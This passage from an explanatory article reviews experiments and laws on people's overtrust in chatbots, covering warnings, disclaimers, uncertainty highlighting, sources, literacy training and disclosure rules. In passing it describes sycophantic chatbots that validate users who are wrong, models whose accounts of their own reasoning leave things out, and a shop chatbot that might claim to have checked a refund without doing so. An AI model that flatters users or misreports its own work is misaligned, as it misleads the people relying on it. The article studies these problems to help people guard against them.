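Ibrahim and colleagues also tested two banners meant to counter the belief that a chatbot's agreement confirms the user is right. Both stated that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. People who saw the banners trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They still felt just as understood by the chatbot, and their opinion of their own conduct didn't detectably change.

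The contrast in the paper's title, between perceptions that shift and influence that doesn't, is less firm than it sounds. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 of a standard deviation, close to the 0.11 by which they lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but only the effect on objectivity ratings was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and the margins of error for belief in being right extend to 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on that belief, though probably not a large one. Since every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, the experiment can't show whether a warning would also make people dismiss support they deserve.

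Users can also avoid giving the chatbot an opinion to agree with. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people who worked on a ranking problem with an AI. When users' errors appeared in the AI's replies, the advice and the users' final results got worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompt writing made the AI copy their wrong rankings less often, but errors from the conversation still spread into its advice.

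### Answering before asking

Someone who has already worked out an answer has something to compare the chatbot's reply with. In 2021, before today's chatbots, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that force people to think, including one that had participants make a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's suggestions did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which gives companies little reason to adopt them.

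Answering a question before seeing a chatbot's advice gives people only limited protection against bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), about 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad, and answered again, earning a bonus for accuracy both times. On the logic questions, when ordinary advice differed from their first answer, they switched to it 66% of the time if it was right and 56% of the time if it was wrong.

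Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the chatbot's answer, so it doesn't show how much worse people would have done if they hadn't. But it suggests why answering first has limited benefit. Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. An accountant who writes down a tax figure before asking a chatbot has more reason to trust their own.

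Koyuturk and colleagues' finding suggests that when users commit to an answer, they should also do so where the chatbot can't read it. A person who types "I think it's B, but what do you say?" gives a sycophantic model an answer to agree with.

### Disclaimers and marks on doubtful words

The same experiment tested three ways to stop people from taking a fluent answer as a sign of knowledge. One group saw a fixed sentence after each piece of advice, reminding them to verify it because the chatbot might lack context. A second group saw words highlighted in red or pink if the model had generated them with low probability. A third group received advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out which option it supported.

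| Logic questions on which the advice differed from the first answer | Ordinary advice | With disclaimer | With doubtful words highlighted | With answer only implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

Highlighting lowered reliance on wrong advice by 18 points and on right advice by 14. By the rule above, highlighting improves decisions only if the chatbot is right in less than about 56% of disagreements. The limit for the implied answer is about 70%. Both limits are rough because the drops in reliance on right advice could be due to chance.

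The plain disclaimer did best. It was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. But the result only just reached significance, and in the counting task none of the three remedies improved this ratio. Participants also saw the disclaimer at most four times, while a regular chatbot user may see it thousands of times. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* itself warns of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing without cause.

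Urging people to distrust an AI can backfire. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images of geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to lower it. The result may not carry over to conversation with a chatbot.

Vague suspicion seems to do little because users have to find the particular fault before they act differently. At the end of the smart-lock experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed people each planted error and asked whether they had noticed it. People had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, 90% where they said they had only suspected something was wrong, and 92% where they said they hadn't noticed it. Their answers were recollections, and some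 people may have claimed to notice an error they had missed.

Marks on individual claims are meant to help users read chatbot output more accurately, but users first have to interpret the marks correctly. In an experiment, Warren and colleagues attached high- or low-confidence labels to both right and wrong answers, including a wrong answer that recommended watering a snake plant every day. People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence label at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the label influenced people about as much as the truth did. There was no sign that the label's influence depended on whether the answer was right, which means a confidence label can help only as far as it is accurate.

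One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested putting the less certain parts of a reply in bold, with a request to check them. The highlighting in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* is similar, but it is based on word probability, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may give a word a low probability simply because several synonyms would fit. Highlighting can even have the opposite of its intended effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. It also reports that marking uncertain relations between things led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead.

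*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about each passage, cautions that when software marks uncertain passages, readers may assume someone has checked the rest. Suppose a reply makes ten claims, two of them false. The software marks three claims, including one of the false ones, and the reader checks those three and corrects the error. One of the seven unmarked claims is still false, an error rate of 14%, compared with 20% for the whole reply. But if she takes the missing marks as approval, she may put that rate at 1%. The answer has improved, but she is still badly overconfident about the unmarked claims. The errors left unmarked may also be the most convincing ones, because methods based on disagreement between repeated answers can't detect a false claim that the model makes every time.

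### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A link to a source addresses the belief that the chatbot has looked something up, because the user can see what the page contains. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links and explanations together. Its 308 participants answered eight yes/no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional system, half of which were wrong, and could open its links but not search the web.

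| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

In the first column, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and few other remedies have had both effects.

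The best format for users depends on how often the system is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when the system's answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong. At those rates, the explanation improves overall accuracy if the system is right on more than about 57% of questions, as most chatbots in use surely are. Someone who most wants to avoid a serious mistake would still do better with the sources alone.

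The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and generally accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers. Random citations would not do that, yet they raised trust in Ding and colleagues' study. Most people (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the system was wrong, those who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, so even people who opened a source usually went along with the wrong answer. More careful people may also have been more likely to click, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links.

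Three of the twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory wrong answers and 83% of the consistent wrong ones. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so rejecting contradictory answers could not lead people to reject a right one here. Only three answers were contradictory, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

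Asking the chatbot again is a weaker check. In a smaller study that led to this experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence fell in 8 cases and rose in 19, sometimes because they took ChatGPT's repetition as new evidence, like the lawyer who asked whether a case was real.

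### Teaching people how chatbots work

If overtrust comes from a wrong idea of how the program works, a good explanation should reduce it. Puppart and Aru (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025) randomly assigned students in their last year of school to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, or not to read it. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text didn't significantly reduce this. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, students who had read the text rejected more of the right suggestions. In terms of the earlier rule, *w* was close to zero and *r* was not, so the text would make people worse off with any chatbot that is sometimes right.

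Students learn from a general explanation that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. Such an explanation can also discourage people from using chatbots. One respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether.

Practice may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) studied 116 French pupils in their early teens, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, then had pupils predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it, judge the result and revise the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information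 the chatbot needed.

Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for the other pupils. For complete prompts, the figures were 74% and 79%. The workshop pupils were therefore more cautious mainly about the incomplete prompts, although the difference between the two kinds of prompt could be due to chance. After using an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

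The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended it missed the test, so the tested groups may have differed before the workshop. Clerc and colleagues also set an easier task than Puppart and Aru did, because an answer to an incomplete prompt tends to be visibly vague, while a wrong solution to a puzzle can look finished. The workshop taught pupils that the chatbot has no access to the sheet in front of them. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against other sources.

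### Programs that state their assumptions

A program can also show users where it may have misunderstood them, as Weizenbaum's geometry script did when it asked about the shape of a ball. He accepted that people sometimes conceal misunderstandings, perhaps out of politeness, but wrote that "we cannot afford to elevate this occasional tactic to a universal strategy."

The script's first question was, "THE ASSUMPTION THAT BALL IS CIRCLE IS CONSISTENT--SHALL I GO ON?" After Weizenbaum settled on a sphere, the program gave the area of the ball, which had a radius of 10, as about 1,257. If it had treated the ball as a circle without asking, it would have printed about 314, and that answer would have looked just as definite.

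The word "consistent" meant only that nothing in the program's memory ruled the assumption out. The user, who knew what a ball was, had to decide whether to accept the assumption. The program asked only when it needed to. When Weizenbaum told it beforehand that a globe was a sphere and a sphere was an object, it calculated the area without asking a question.

Today's clarifying questions collect missing facts in a similar way, and the symptom checkers described earlier became much more accurate when they interviewed users. But users can't tell from these questions how the chatbot then used their replies. In the smart-lock experiment, clarifying questions made people accept more recommendations, both correct and faulty, and feel more confident about using them without changes (68 out of 100, compared with 61). The questions hardly helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, so their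 benefit has to come from better answers.

Weizenbaum's program showed the user its assumption at the point where he could reject it. A shopping assistant could do the same by listing each of the user's requirements beside the matching detail of the product it recommends: "Needed within one week. Delivery takes two weeks." This would have put both figures in front of the people in the smart-lock experiment who missed the deadline. The suggestion would need testing against a version that only asks questions.

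Weizenbaum's program printed an assumption because it was about to calculate with it. But a language model produces a list of assumptions the way it produces any other text, and the list may leave out the one that affected the answer, as models' accounts of their own reasoning often do. Stated assumptions are most useful when the user can check them. Ana can confirm that she bought the kettle nine days ago, but she can't confirm "I am assuming that your order record is correct" if the chatbot never opened the record.

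### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly chosen notices. WUWM, a public radio station in Milwaukee, reports that states such as New York and California want companies to remind users that companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, aren't real. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure more broadly, and a separate rule in it mentions automation bias.

| Rule | Date of application | What it requires |
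|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, at the latest when they first interact with it, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Originally 2 August 2026; the European Parliament and the member states have backed 2 December 2027 for most of the systems concerned | Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias |
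| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Operators must notify users at the start, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they aren't communicating with a human |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled; users known to be minors must also get a reminder, and a suggestion to take a break, at least every three hours |

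New York and California also require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026.

Article 50 and the two state laws address the belief that a person is writing. That belief is probably rare among users of well-known chatbots, and the EU and California both allow for this by not requiring the basic notice where nobody would be misled. New York's reminders go to everyone who uses a companion chatbot, including the lonely adults whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about. But a reminder repeated every three hours reappears after it scrolls off the screen, unlike the notice in Wongbandue's chat with Billie.

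Article 14 comes closest to dealing with overtrust, but it protects few chatbot users. It is meant for staff who oversee high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess credit. Someone asking a general chatbot about a medicine usually falls outside it. The rule also aims to make overseers aware of the bias, but the experiments with warnings and lessons give little reason to think that awareness is enough to prevent it.

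Since February 2025 the AI Act has also required companies to take steps to make their staff sufficiently literate in AI, though the European Commission has proposed softening this duty. Such training could correct the belief that a chatbot looks up every answer, but only among employees. Its effect would depend on whether it resembles the French workshop or the text that Puppart and Aru's students read.

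None of these rules deals directly with the belief that a chatbot knows the user's situation, that a fluent answer shows knowledge, or that agreement is confirmation. They also don't determine whether a company must honour what its chatbot promises. Courts settle that under ordinary liability law, as the tribunal did for Air Canada. The New York and California rules exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service. Article 50 would require a shop's chatbot in Europe to disclose that it is an AI system, but the chatbot could still write "I've checked, and the refund applies" without showing the customer any record of a check.
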